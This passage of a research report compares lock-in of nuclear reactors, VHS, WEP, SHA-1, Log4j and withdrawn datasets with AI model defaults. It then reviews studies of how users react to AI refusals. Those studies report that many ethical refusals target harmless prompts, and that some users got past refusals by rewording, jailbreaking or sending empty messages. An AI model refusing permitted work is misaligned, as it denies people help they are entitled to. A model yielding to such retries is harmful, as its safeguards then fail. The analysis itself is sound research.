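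Most of the world's power reactors now use light water. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) explains this with the theory of increasing returns that Arthur used, and traces light water's lead to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955 with a light-water reactor. The Navy also tried sodium cooling in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*. Sodium reacts violently with water, and after leaks in the *Seawolf*'s steam plant, the Navy replaced the reactor with a light-water one.

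Safety and reliability therefore influenced the Navy's choice, since its own crews would have suffered from a failure. But the Navy was choosing a reactor for submarines, and light water then spread to power stations on land, where the risks were different. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a design from the naval programme.

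Government money turned this early start into a large lead. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of federal research spending just after the war and about 10% in the early 1960s. Around 40% of the commission's research budget went to power reactors. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, hoping to earn it back on later orders. Each new plant gave engineers more experience, which made the next one more attractive. Even France, which had developed its own gas-cooled design, switched to light water in 1969.

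The main safety argument against light water reactors is that if cooling fails after shutdown, the fuel can melt within hours. At first, the fuel still gives off about 6% of the heat it produced at full power, which is nearly 200 megawatts in a large reactor. A compact core is useful in a submarine, but it leaves little material to absorb this heat. Some gas-cooled designs spread the same power through a much larger mass of graphite, which warms up slowly and gives operators more time.

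Some writers conclude that the nuclear industry made a serious mistake by settling on light-water reactors. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. The Understanding Society blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims that light water blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical".

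That claim is difficult to prove. Engineers know the faults of light-water reactors in detail because companies have built hundreds of them, while many of the supposedly better designs exist only as prototypes or on paper. Designs usually look cheaper and safer before anyone has built them. Where countries did build other types in numbers, the results were mixed. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well, but a gas-cooled plant that Britain ordered at Dungeness in 1965 produced no electricity until 1983. The graphite-moderated reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was very different from the gas-cooled designs that critics of light water prefer, but it shows that other types can fail badly too.

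Cowan's evidence is therefore stronger on how light water got its lead than on whether the world would have been safer without it. With equal spending, a rival design might have turned out better or revealed problems of its own.

The companies that bought the first commercial nuclear plants had little chance of judging their safety from experience. Suppose one design has a severe accident on average once in 1,000 years of operation and another once in 10,000. If 20 reactors of each design run for five years, or 100 years of operation per design, the more dangerous design has about a 10% chance of at least one severe accident and the safer one about 1%. Most likely neither has any, so the two look equally safe, as untested AI agents do.

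Utilities also had less reason to care about safety because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what they would have to pay for an accident and committed the government to covering part of the damage. The Department of Energy study describes the value of this protection as highly uncertain, but reports estimates that, through 2005, it was worth at least as much as the government's civilian reactor research budget for 1954 to 1972. The law covered every design, so it did not directly favour light water, but it reduced what a utility could gain by paying more for a safer reactor.

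### VHS and Betamax

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and another Japanese company, JVC, followed with VHS in 1976. Neither machine could play the other's tapes. Sony had a head start and a better reputation, and Betamax pictures were at least as good. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes how Betamax lost anyway. Its share of the two formats' combined production fell from 61% in 1976 to 40% in 1978 and 20% in 1984. Annual Betamax sales still rose until 1984 because the whole market was growing so quickly. Total sales would have hidden the format's falling share, just as cumulative downloads can hide the decline of an AI model.

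The first Betamax tapes lasted only an hour. The American company RCA had already tested 200 of its own recorders with customers and concluded that people needed at least two hours. VHS offered two hours from the start, and Sony matched this five months later. RCA then asked for a machine that could record a whole football game. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, assigned 70 engineers to the problem and doubled the playing time to four hours within two months, although JVC's staff objected to the loss of picture quality. Sony took until 1979 to offer more than four hours.

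Cusumano and colleagues give even more weight to the companies' alliances. Sony did not want to build machines for other firms to sell under their own names, and in 1975 it refused Hitachi a licence. JVC supplied machines to its partners and let them help improve the format. By 1978, VHS companies could make 126,000 recorders a month and Betamax companies 65,000. When RCA chose VHS, several other American brands followed because they expected RCA's format to win, much as in Katz and Shapiro's model.

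VHS already brought in an estimated 70% to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue in 1980, before rentals and sales of recorded films doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. Shops stocked the format that most customers owned, which gave new customers another reason to buy it. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won without the film business, though Betamax might have survived as a second format.

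According to a teaching case from NYU Stern, JVC won the contest but earned little from it because it had shared the technology so freely. Developers who let anyone host their models have the same difficulty making money.

### Did pornography decide the video contest?

The Skeptic's *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars* disputes the popular story that customers bought VHS because Sony refused to allow pornography on Betamax and JVC had no such objection. If true, the story would be a striking example of a restrictive product losing to a permissive one.

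But Betamax owners could get pornography. Digital Trends reports that Patchen Barss investigated the story for his book *The Erotic Engine* and concluded it was a myth. Sony's policy applied only to tapes Sony itself produced, and other companies sold plenty of pornography for Betamax. In Computerwoche's *Porn industry may be decider in Blu-ray, HD-DVD battle*, a member of the industry also recalls that the industry released films on both Betamax and VHS.

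The timing also doesn't fit the claim that pornography decided the contest. The main alliances formed between 1975 and 1977, and VHS took the lead in 1978. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American VCR owners bought no prerecorded tapes, and many people used their machines to record television. Even if every prerecorded tape had been pornographic, at most a quarter of American owners could have chosen a format for the tapes they bought.

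A quarter of buyers could still have decided a close contest, and in Arthur's model even a difference of one or two percentage points can matter. But these tape buyers would also have needed to find pornography much harder to get on Betamax, and there is no good evidence that they did. VHS shops probably had a larger selection of it by 1980, but they had more films of every kind because VHS was already ahead.

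This evidence is good enough to reject the claim that pornography decided the contest, but not to rule out a small effect. Cusumano and colleagues don't mention pornography, which may mean it was unimportant or that the companies they consulted preferred not to discuss it. The industry member was remembering events from decades earlier. Sales figures from 1976 to 1978, broken down by format and type of film, would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published any.

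Pornography may still have persuaded people to buy video recorders, increasing sales of both formats without helping VHS to beat Betamax. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* describes research by the historian Jonathan Coopersmith on how sex has encouraged people to adopt new technologies.

The Betamax case is weaker evidence about refusals than the popular story suggests. Sony's policy hardly restricted Betamax owners, because other companies supplied what Sony would not. Uncensored derivatives do the same for users who find an open-weight model too strict. The comparison doesn't hold for people using a hosted model they can't change, because they can avoid its refusals only by switching to another model.

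### Limits of the analogy

These three famous contests are too skewed a sample to show how often safety decides the winner. Economists interested in lock-in looked for cases in which a questionable product had won, and Cowan used the history of reactors to illustrate a theory that already existed. Cases in which the safer product won get less attention because they aren't puzzling. In the late 1880s, for example, the modern "safety" bicycle replaced the high-wheeled penny-farthing, whose riders often went over the handlebars. Riders could see that danger and suffered from it themselves, and under the theory those are the conditions in which safety should sell. But safety wasn't the only reason the new bicycles won, because air-filled tyres also made them faster and more comfortable.

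Software is also much cheaper to copy than a power station or a video recorder. The first Betamax cost about $800, so few households would have bought a VHS machine as well. A developer can keep two open-weight models on the same computer and use the more secure one only for tasks that involve untrusted web pages. Factory capacity helped VHS win, but a million people can download a new model without any manufacturing. Computing power can still limit how many people a hosting company can serve, but cheap copying should generally make it easier for several defaults to coexist and for a newcomer to catch up.

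It also makes the contests faster. VHS took about two years to overtake Betamax and several more to drive it out, and alternating current took decades to replace direct current. Regulators had time to respond to Edison's warnings while utilities were still building their networks. With AI models, a rule that takes two years to write may arrive after developers have moved to another default.

But an old model remains usable after people switch to another, because a downloaded copy needs no further supplies from its developer. Betamax owners, by contrast, eventually needed new tapes, which Sony stopped making in 2016, according to ANSI, the American standards organisation.

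## How long flawed technical defaults stayed in use

A product can become a standard and turn out to be unsafe after it is widely adopted. Examples in computing include WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi; SHA-1, a function for checking that data hasn't changed; and Log4j, a software library. Researchers also kept using two image collections, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, after their creators withdrew them. Each problem became public on a known date, so it is possible to examine how much publicity alone reduced use and how much the reduction depended on a gatekeeper, meaning someone with the power to refuse the flawed version.

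### WEP

Wi-Fi sends data by radio, so anyone nearby can pick it up. The original 1997 standard included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), and router set-up programs often listed it first.

WEP encrypts each packet of data with a key made of a fixed secret and a 24-bit number that changes from packet to packet and is sent unencrypted. In 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that an eavesdropper can learn a little about the secret from packets that use certain numbers, and can work out all of it after collecting enough packets. A longer key barely helped. By 2007, researchers could break into a busy WEP network in about a minute.

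The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade group that owns the Wi-Fi trademark, introduced WPA as a stopgap for WEP in 2003 and WPA2 as a full replacement in 2004. Engineers had designed WPA to run on old hardware after a software update, but most pre-2003 access points couldn't take the update. Every device on a network also had to support the new method. A shop with one old barcode scanner that understood only WEP had to replace the scanner, run a second network or keep everything on WEP. The shop faced a switching cost rather than excess inertia, because it owned all the devices and didn't have to wait for anyone else to move.

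From March 2006, the Wi-Fi Alliance required new products carrying the Wi-Fi name to support WPA2. Few manufacturers could ignore this requirement, but it didn't apply to devices people already owned, and buyers of new routers could often still choose WEP.

The payment card industry had more power over existing networks. In 2005, thieves got into the computers of TJX, an American retailer, through a shop's WEP network and went on to steal more than 45 million card numbers. The industry later banned WEP for handling card payments, in new systems after March 2009 and in all systems after June 2010, nine years after the flaw became public.

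In 2016, the security vendor Kaspersky examined more than 30 million Wi-Fi hotspots and found that about 3% used WEP and about 25% had no encryption. The data came from hotspots that Kaspersky's customers had connected to, so home networks may have differed. It is also hard to say how much the certification rule contributed to WEP's decline, because many people would have bought a faster router anyway.

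### SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. According to NIST, the US standards agency, even a slight change to the file alters the string dramatically, so people can use the string to check that nobody has tampered with the file. One hash function, SHA-1, became part of a federal standard in 1995. Websites came to rely on it for their certificates, which prove to a browser that a site is genuine.

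The danger is a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash. An attacker who can make collisions could prepare a harmless certificate and a fraudulent one with the same hash, get a certificate authority (a company that vouches for websites) to sign the harmless one, and copy the signature to the other. A SHA-1 hash has 160 bits, so finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues found a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. This was still too much computing for a real attack, but it showed SHA-1 was weaker than its designers had intended.

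NIST deprecated the SHA-1 hash function in 2011 and barred it from most new digital signatures in 2013, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). A stronger family of hash functions, SHA-2, already existed, but the great majority of website certificates still used SHA-1 in early 2014.

Browser makers then set deadlines. Microsoft announced in late 2013 that Windows would stop trusting SHA-1 certificates, and Google announced in 2014 that Chrome would show increasingly serious warnings about them. A site that ignored the deadline would lose visitors because they would see a warning page instead. By October 2016, Mozilla found SHA-1 in 0.8% of the secure connections it measured in Firefox, down from 3.5% in May. SecurityWeek reports that certificate authorities had stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates by January 2017. The main browsers began to reject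 them over the next few months.

In February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI Amsterdam, a Dutch research institute, disclosed the first practical way to make a SHA-1 collision (Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022)). Nearly all websites had already stopped using SHA-1. They had mostly ignored its theoretical weakness for nine years, then switched within about three years of the browsers' announcements. Switching also took fairly little extra work, because certificates expire and owners have to replace them anyway.

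SHA-1 has lasted much longer elsewhere. In December 2022, NIST announced that it plans to retire SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's attack. After that, the federal government may not buy cryptographic modules (the components that do the encryption) that still use it. NIST's validation programme listed 2,272 modules with SHA-1 at the time. SIDN's *NIST fully retires the SHA-1 hash function* advised owners of cryptographically signed domain names to check whether theirs needed to switch.

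The web and these other uses had the same flaw, publicity and replacement, but only the web had browsers that could refuse to connect. This is about the closest the history comes to a controlled comparison, though some of the other uses don't depend on collisions being hard to find, so their owners had less reason to hurry.

### Log4j

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. Until December 2021, it had a flaw called Log4Shell. If an attacker typed specially written text into a field such as a username box, and the program recorded it, Log4j could contact the attacker's server and run whatever code it found there. Attackers made nearly a million attempts in the first three days, according to ITPro's *Log4j*.

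Log4j's maintainers released a fix within days. But many programs contained Log4j only because another library they used included it, and their developers didn't always know it was there. Google's researchers found 35,863 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, or 8% of everything in the store (Paganini, 2021, *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns*).

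The share of downloads that were vulnerable fell quickly at first and then slowly:

| When | Vulnerable share of Log4j downloads |
|---|---|
| Early January 2022 | Nearly half |
| More than a month after the fix | Roughly 30% |
| December 2022 | About 25% |
| 2025 | About 13% |

The January figure is from the security vendor Sonatype, as reported in ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. The next is from Senate testimony by David Nalley, president of the foundation that maintains Log4j. He said that users were still downloading 10,000 unpatched copies an hour, according to ASIS International's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*. Cloud Wars reported the December 2022 figure from Maven Central data. For the latest figure, Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports about 40 million vulnerable downloads out of nearly 300 million. The vulnerable share ranged from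 8% in France and Brazil to 29% in India.

Sonatype sells tools that stop companies from downloading flawed software, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It runs Maven Central and can count the downloads directly, but downloads are as poor a guide to actual use here as they are for AI models. Two years after the disclosure, Veracode, another security vendor, examined 38,278 applications that used Log4j and found the original flaw in 2.8% of them. Its customers pay for security checks and are probably more careful than most, so that figure may be too low for software in general.

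JDOM2, a library for handling a common document format, also got a simple fix in 2021, but by Sonatype's figures the vulnerable version still made up 58% of its downloads in 2025. The flaw lets an attacker crash a program but not take it over, and it never made headlines. Severity and publicity together therefore seem to matter a great deal to how long a flawed version stays in use.

The effort of upgrading probably matters too. Developers who want to leave version 2.6 of Commons Lang, a set of general-purpose tools, have to rewrite much of the code that uses it. In the months after a fix came out in July 2025, 99.88% of downloads were still of vulnerable versions. But those developers had only a few months to upgrade, while Log4j users had four years.

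The US government ordered federal agencies to deal with the Log4j flaw within days, and the Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it might take legal action against those that failed to protect consumers. But Maven Central continued to offer the vulnerable versions. Removing them could have broken older programs that needed those exact files.

### Withdrawn datasets

In the other cases, people who kept using the flawed product mostly put themselves or their customers at risk, but the datasets DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M mainly wronged the people in the pictures. DukeMTMC came from video of people walking around Duke University. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million photographs of people it called celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary people. Neither group had agreed to help train recognition systems. The datasets' creators took them down in April 2019, after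 an investigation drew attention to the lack of consent and to the use of both datasets by companies tied to mass surveillance.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined a 20% sample of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. A derivative here could be an edited version of the data or a model trained on it. They recorded how papers published in 2020 had used the data:

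| | Original dataset | Derivative dataset | Pre-trained model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | 1 | 72 | 0 | 73 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 11 | 17 | 26 | 54 |

Multiplying by five gives about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in one year. The true numbers are probably higher, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative. But some researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawal. The counts therefore show that the withdrawals had little immediate effect, but not how long the datasets stayed in use.

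Withdrawing the original datasets had little effect because most people were using derivatives. DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative that was still available, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC. Twenty online repositories also still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

The creators also hadn't told people to stop using the datasets. An apology for DukeMTMC appeared in Duke's student newspaper but not on the dataset's website, and Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over". Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, compared six datasets that their creators had fully or partly withdrawn. Only the creators of Tiny Images asked users to stop using the data and delete their copies. People still kept sharing and using it, so the request wasn't enough to end its use, though it may have reduced it.

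Academic conferences decide which papers to publish, so they could have restricted the use of withdrawn datasets. CVPR (2021), a leading computer vision conference, added a rule about such datasets in November 2021, two and a half years after the withdrawals. Under the 2026 version, using one still "should invite very close scrutiny" from reviewers but is not in itself grounds for rejection.

CVPR also forbids reviewers to demand results on a withdrawn dataset, which may be the more useful half of the rule. Researchers test new methods on old datasets so that they can compare the results with earlier ones, which is a network effect. A reviewer who insisted on the comparison would make a withdrawn dataset harder to stop using. But *About Datasets*, Kellenberger's advice to authors for the conference, accepts that some may feel they need a withdrawn dataset when "fair comparison is impossible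 in any other way". That could be fairly common for a popular dataset.

Some researchers still use DukeMTMC. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) tests its method on six datasets, three of them derived from DukeMTMC, even though it notes that the creators abandoned the data over privacy concerns. It promises not to release the related code or models. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) lists DukeMTMC as one of the two most common datasets in the work it covers.

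These are examples rather than counts, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 study. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M, against 21 in the earlier study. It may have missed some, because it relied on Google searches after GitHub's own search found nothing.

Medical datasets have had similar problems more recently. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes how two statisticians traced 124 papers to two datasets of doubtful origin on Kaggle, Google's data-sharing site. When they complained about one paper, an author pointed to 25 other articles that had used the same data, treating popularity as a sign of quality. Kaggle replied that the datasets didn't break its rules and left them up.

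Kaggle did remove a different dataset, of supposed stroke patients' faces, after a dental journal complained that it infringed copyright, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). Unlike the copyright holder, future patients had no legal claim, only an interest in good research. Journals have retracted several papers based on the doubtful datasets, but more such papers have since appeared.

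Springer Nature retracted 38 papers that used an autism dataset containing photographs of children (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*). Several papers from other publishers that used it remain available without a retraction.

Even after a paper is retracted, some copies may not be marked as retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contained about a third of them. For 79% of the ones it checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so a model trained on it would have no way to learn that those papers had been withdrawn.

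### Was publicity ever enough?

| | Problem made public | Replacement | What forced the change | Remaining use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEP | 2001 | WPA in 2003, WPA2 in 2004 | Certification of new devices from 2006, and a card-industry ban by 2010 | About 3% of hotspots in 2016 |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | SHA-2, already available | Browsers for websites by 2017, and NIST for federal purchases after 2030 | Almost none on public websites, but some in other software |
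| Log4j | December 2021 | A fixed version within days | Mainly attacks and publicity, plus orders to US agencies | About 13% of downloads in 2025 |
| DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M | 2019 | Other datasets, but without the same earlier results for comparison | No firm rule, though CVPR has discouraged their use since 2021 | Hundreds of papers in 2020, and at least a few in 2025 |

Publicity didn't completely end the use of flawed defaults in any of these cases, but it had the most effect with Log4j. Within about a month, over half of downloads were safe, even though nobody had blocked the old version. Conditions were unusually favorable because companies could see the attacks and were the likely victims, and the fix was free and needed little new code. Even so, the vulnerable share then took about three years to fall from 25% to 13%.

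Publicity had the least effect on use of the datasets, where the people who had to change their behaviour weren't the ones being harmed. The economic theory in the earlier sections predicts this, since researchers who stopped using DukeMTMC lost an easy comparison with earlier work and gained nothing in return.

SHA-1 is the best evidence that gatekeepers matter. The security risk was distant, but a browser maker could make websites that kept using SHA-1 lose visitors immediately. A shared deadline also let everyone prepare for the same date. Wi-Fi's certification rule was weaker because it covered only new devices, and CVPR's rule was weaker still because it allowed exceptions.

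Gatekeepers may get too much credit, however, because they tend to act when they have little to lose. If Chrome had blocked SHA-1 in 2014, it would have cut its users off from most secure websites, and many of them would have changed browsers. Google started with warnings, and the browser makers began blocking sites only when few still used SHA-1. Some of the decline in SHA-1 would probably have happened anyway as old certificates and computers went out of use. Like the standards contests, these four well-known cases are a skewed sample, so they can't show how often publicity works.

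### What carries over to model weights

Model weights are most like the datasets, because nobody can recall either once people have downloaded them. *HABIT* (2026), which describes a set of videos for training robots, promises to delete a participant's recordings on request but warns that this won't remove copies other people already have. Any one of those people can put a withdrawn file back online. Someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it. A developer can publish a cleaned version, but users have to choose it over the copy they have. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that LAION-5B's makers released a cleaned version of the image collection eight months after taking it down.

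Log4j's maintainers couldn't patch other people's programs remotely either, but developers could replace the library without changing the rest of their code. Someone running an unmodified open-weight model can likewise download the corrected file and replace the old one. The owner of a derivative, however, would have to repeat their own training on the corrected base model, so their position is more like that of developers stuck on Commons Lang 2.6.

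Gatekeeping would also be harder for models than for certificates. Browsers can reject SHA-1 certificates automatically because each certificate specifies its hash function. Models have no label showing whether they resist hijacking, and a derivative's page may not even name its base model. SHA-1's replacement, SHA-2, had no practical attack against it, while every leading language model is somewhat vulnerable to jailbreaking or hijacking. A gatekeeper would have to decide how much vulnerability to allow and then measure it, and CAISI's hijacking tests suggest that measuring it reliably would be difficult.

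Hosting companies are the closest equivalent to browser makers, because they could replace a flawed model with a corrected one for all their customers overnight. The maintainers of serving programs could change a preset just as quickly. But a host that refuses a popular model alone may lose customers to another host, so hosts would need to act together, roughly as the browser makers did.

New AI models are released much more often than new routers. People who bought a router for its speed also got better encryption, and AI users who switch to a more capable model might likewise get a safer one. A flawed model could then lose most of its users before any gatekeeper acted, as long as its successor didn't have the same flaw.

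The benefit of most users leaving a flawed default depends on who is at risk. If 3% of users keep an agent that is easy to hijack, most of the danger is to them, and the other 97% are safer than before. If the flaw is that a model will help with a cyberattack, the few remaining copies matter far more, because people who want that help will look for them or may have kept the old version on purpose.

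## How users respond when a model refuses

The economic theory suggests that users notice refusals at once but rarely see the harm that refusals prevent. If so, a model that refuses often should lose users. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction with votes, conversation logs and experiments.

A user who gets a refusal may dislike it but carry on, end the conversation, or switch to another model. Only switching affects which model becomes the default, and people annoyed by a refusal may still use the same model the next day. There is strong evidence that people dislike refusals and some evidence that refusals end conversations, but no study has yet followed users to see whether refusals make them switch.

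### Votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a small language model to label the rest. The model's labels matched the hand labels on 88% of the responses it had not seen in training.

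The labels separate ethical refusals, which cite law, morality or safety, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as being unable to look up today's gold price. They also identify responses that give an ethical warning before attempting the task.

| Response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Ethical warning, then an attempt | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
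| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Both models respond to the same prompt, so the low win rate can't simply be due to refused prompts being unusual. Models that refuse a lot might also be worse in other ways, but after adjusting for which models were competing and for response length, Pasch still finds that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points. The many ties probably include cases where both models refused.

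Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of responses. About 70% of them were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool can miss harmful requests, but many of these refusals were probably unnecessary. Refusals lost far more often than they won, though voters were a little more forgiving when the tool had flagged the prompt. Refusals won 11% of the time for flagged prompts, compared with 7% for unflagged prompts, and 15% when the prompt concerned illegal activity.

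Longer refusals did better with voters, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives. But models may also write longer refusals when a request is less serious, so voters may not have liked the length itself.

Chatbot Arena's voters are volunteers, many of whom probably enjoy testing models, and the site doesn't record why they voted as they did. They also vote only on their own behalf, not for anyone a refusal might protect.

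### Does a refusal end the conversation?

The most direct way to test whether refusals drive users away is to refuse some users at random. Companies are reluctant to do this because it would also mean deliberately answering some risky prompts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead used a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who gets which treatment.

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one set of logs, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for an episode of the cartoon *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once.

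Kireyev applied this idea to 15 models, using logs from two research sites, LMSYS and WildChat. Kireyev kept only conversations whose opening prompt got more than a minimal risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool, since models rarely refuse other prompts for safety reasons. An AI judge labelled whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and Kireyev measured whether the user then sent another message.

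Exact duplicates are too rare to answer the question on their own. Kireyev therefore trained statistical models to estimate, from a prompt's wording and risk score, how likely the AI model was to refuse it and how likely the user was to continue after an answer. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, the estimated chance of continuing after an answer was 29%. The user left, so the conversation counts as −29 points; if the user had stayed, it would have counted as +71. Averaging these differences over all 5,943 refused conversations with that AI model, with a correction based on the answered ones, gives an estimated drop of 13.4 percentage points in the share of users who continue.

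Kireyev calls users' tendency to leave after a refusal "refusal aversion". The study has 19 results because four of the models appear in two sets of conversations. Thirteen of the 19 met its standards for precision.

| Model | Conversations | Change in the share who continue (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
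| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
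| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (base) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 results, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who continued, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six show no clear effect, but some are much less precise than others. The GPT-4.1-mini result rules out a drop of even one point. The risky GPT-4o-mini result is compatible with no drop or a drop of 11 points, and the GPT-3.5-turbo result is too imprecise to show much either way.

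The table covers 11 models, of which only Llama-13b, Koala and the two Vicunas are open-weight. Refusals had a clear effect for both Vicunas. Llama-13b is a base model without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse, and Kireyev suggests that aversion to refusals may arise mainly with safety-trained models. It is also possible that a base model's ordinary replies are so erratic that users find a refusal no more disappointing.

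#### Why raw comparisons mislead

Among people who sent risky prompts to Koala-13b, those who got a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than those who got an answer. After adjusting for the prompts, the difference falls to 3 points and could be zero.

An invented example shows how refusals can appear to drive users away even when they have no effect. Suppose 100 people type something shocking just to see what the model does, and 10% of them continue whether the model refuses or answers. Another 100 ask for a violent story, and 50% of them continue either way. The model refuses 80 of the shocking prompts and 20 of the story requests. Of the 100 people it refuses, 8 + 10 = 18 continue. Of the 100 it answers, 2 + 40 = 42 continue. The rate is 24 percentage points lower after a refusal only because the model refused more of the people who were unlikely to continue anyway.

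A company that looked only at its raw logs could therefore greatly overestimate how many users it loses because of its safety training. It might then weaken that training and still lose those users.

#### Why the strictest model is the hardest to measure

Llama-2-13b-chat is probably the most relevant model in the study because it is open-weight, strict and part of a family that was once a default. It refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated chance of a refusal was above 90%. The method needs similar prompts that the model sometimes answered, but many of Llama 2's refusals had hardly any.

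Kireyev estimates that Llama 2's refusals caused a loss of 24.5 points, but the interval runs from about 13 to 36 points, too wide to meet the study's standard. The estimate falls to 18 points when prompts that were almost certain to be refused or answered are left out. Refusals probably made some of Llama 2's users leave, but the size of the loss depends heavily on guesses about prompts the model almost never answered. Whether fewer people adopted such a strict model is a separate question.

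#### How many conversations refusals end

These percentages apply only to conversations in which the model refused a risky prompt, so the share of all conversations lost is much smaller. Vicuna-33b refused 600 risky prompts in a sample of 22,685 conversations. If each refusal lowered the chance of continuing by 11.9 points, refusals ended about 71 conversations that would otherwise have continued, or 0.3% of the total. For Llama-2-13b-chat, the same calculation gives roughly 1% to 2.5%.

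These figures leave out refusals of prompts with very low risk scores, and those refusals may annoy users the most. They also count conversations rather than people. The loss would matter more if it fell on a few heavy users who never came back.

Continuing a conversation after a refusal is not a sign of satisfaction. Among users who wrote something after a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% tried to jailbreak the model. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an extreme case, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often then produced what it had just refused. These users count as continuing, which helps to explain the positive estimate for this model. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell from 8.2 points to 1.9.

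The effect of a refusal also depends on who is using the model. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in WildChat's general traffic and 2.9 in the sample chosen for risky prompts. People who often send risky prompts may be used to refusals and know how to get around them.

The method can't rule out hidden differences between refused and answered prompts, such as a jailbreak phrase that the model detects but the statistical models miss. For six of the 13 results, a hidden difference could overturn the finding only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal. Some of the smaller effects are less certain: when Kireyev used a different AI judge to label refusals, the Vicuna-13b effect was no longer clear, while Llama-13b showed a small loss. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers writing in English, and the models date from 2023 to 2025. The estimates are therefore better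 evidence that refusals can end conversations than of how often they do in current products.

### How wording and frequency change the reaction

If people object mainly to the way a model refuses, a developer could keep its safeguards and lose fewer users. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested this with 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight replies. Participants read a question and an imagined reason for asking it, either harmless or malicious, instead of writing their own requests. For example, they might ask how to light a fire without matches because they were going camping, or because they wanted to destroy evidence.

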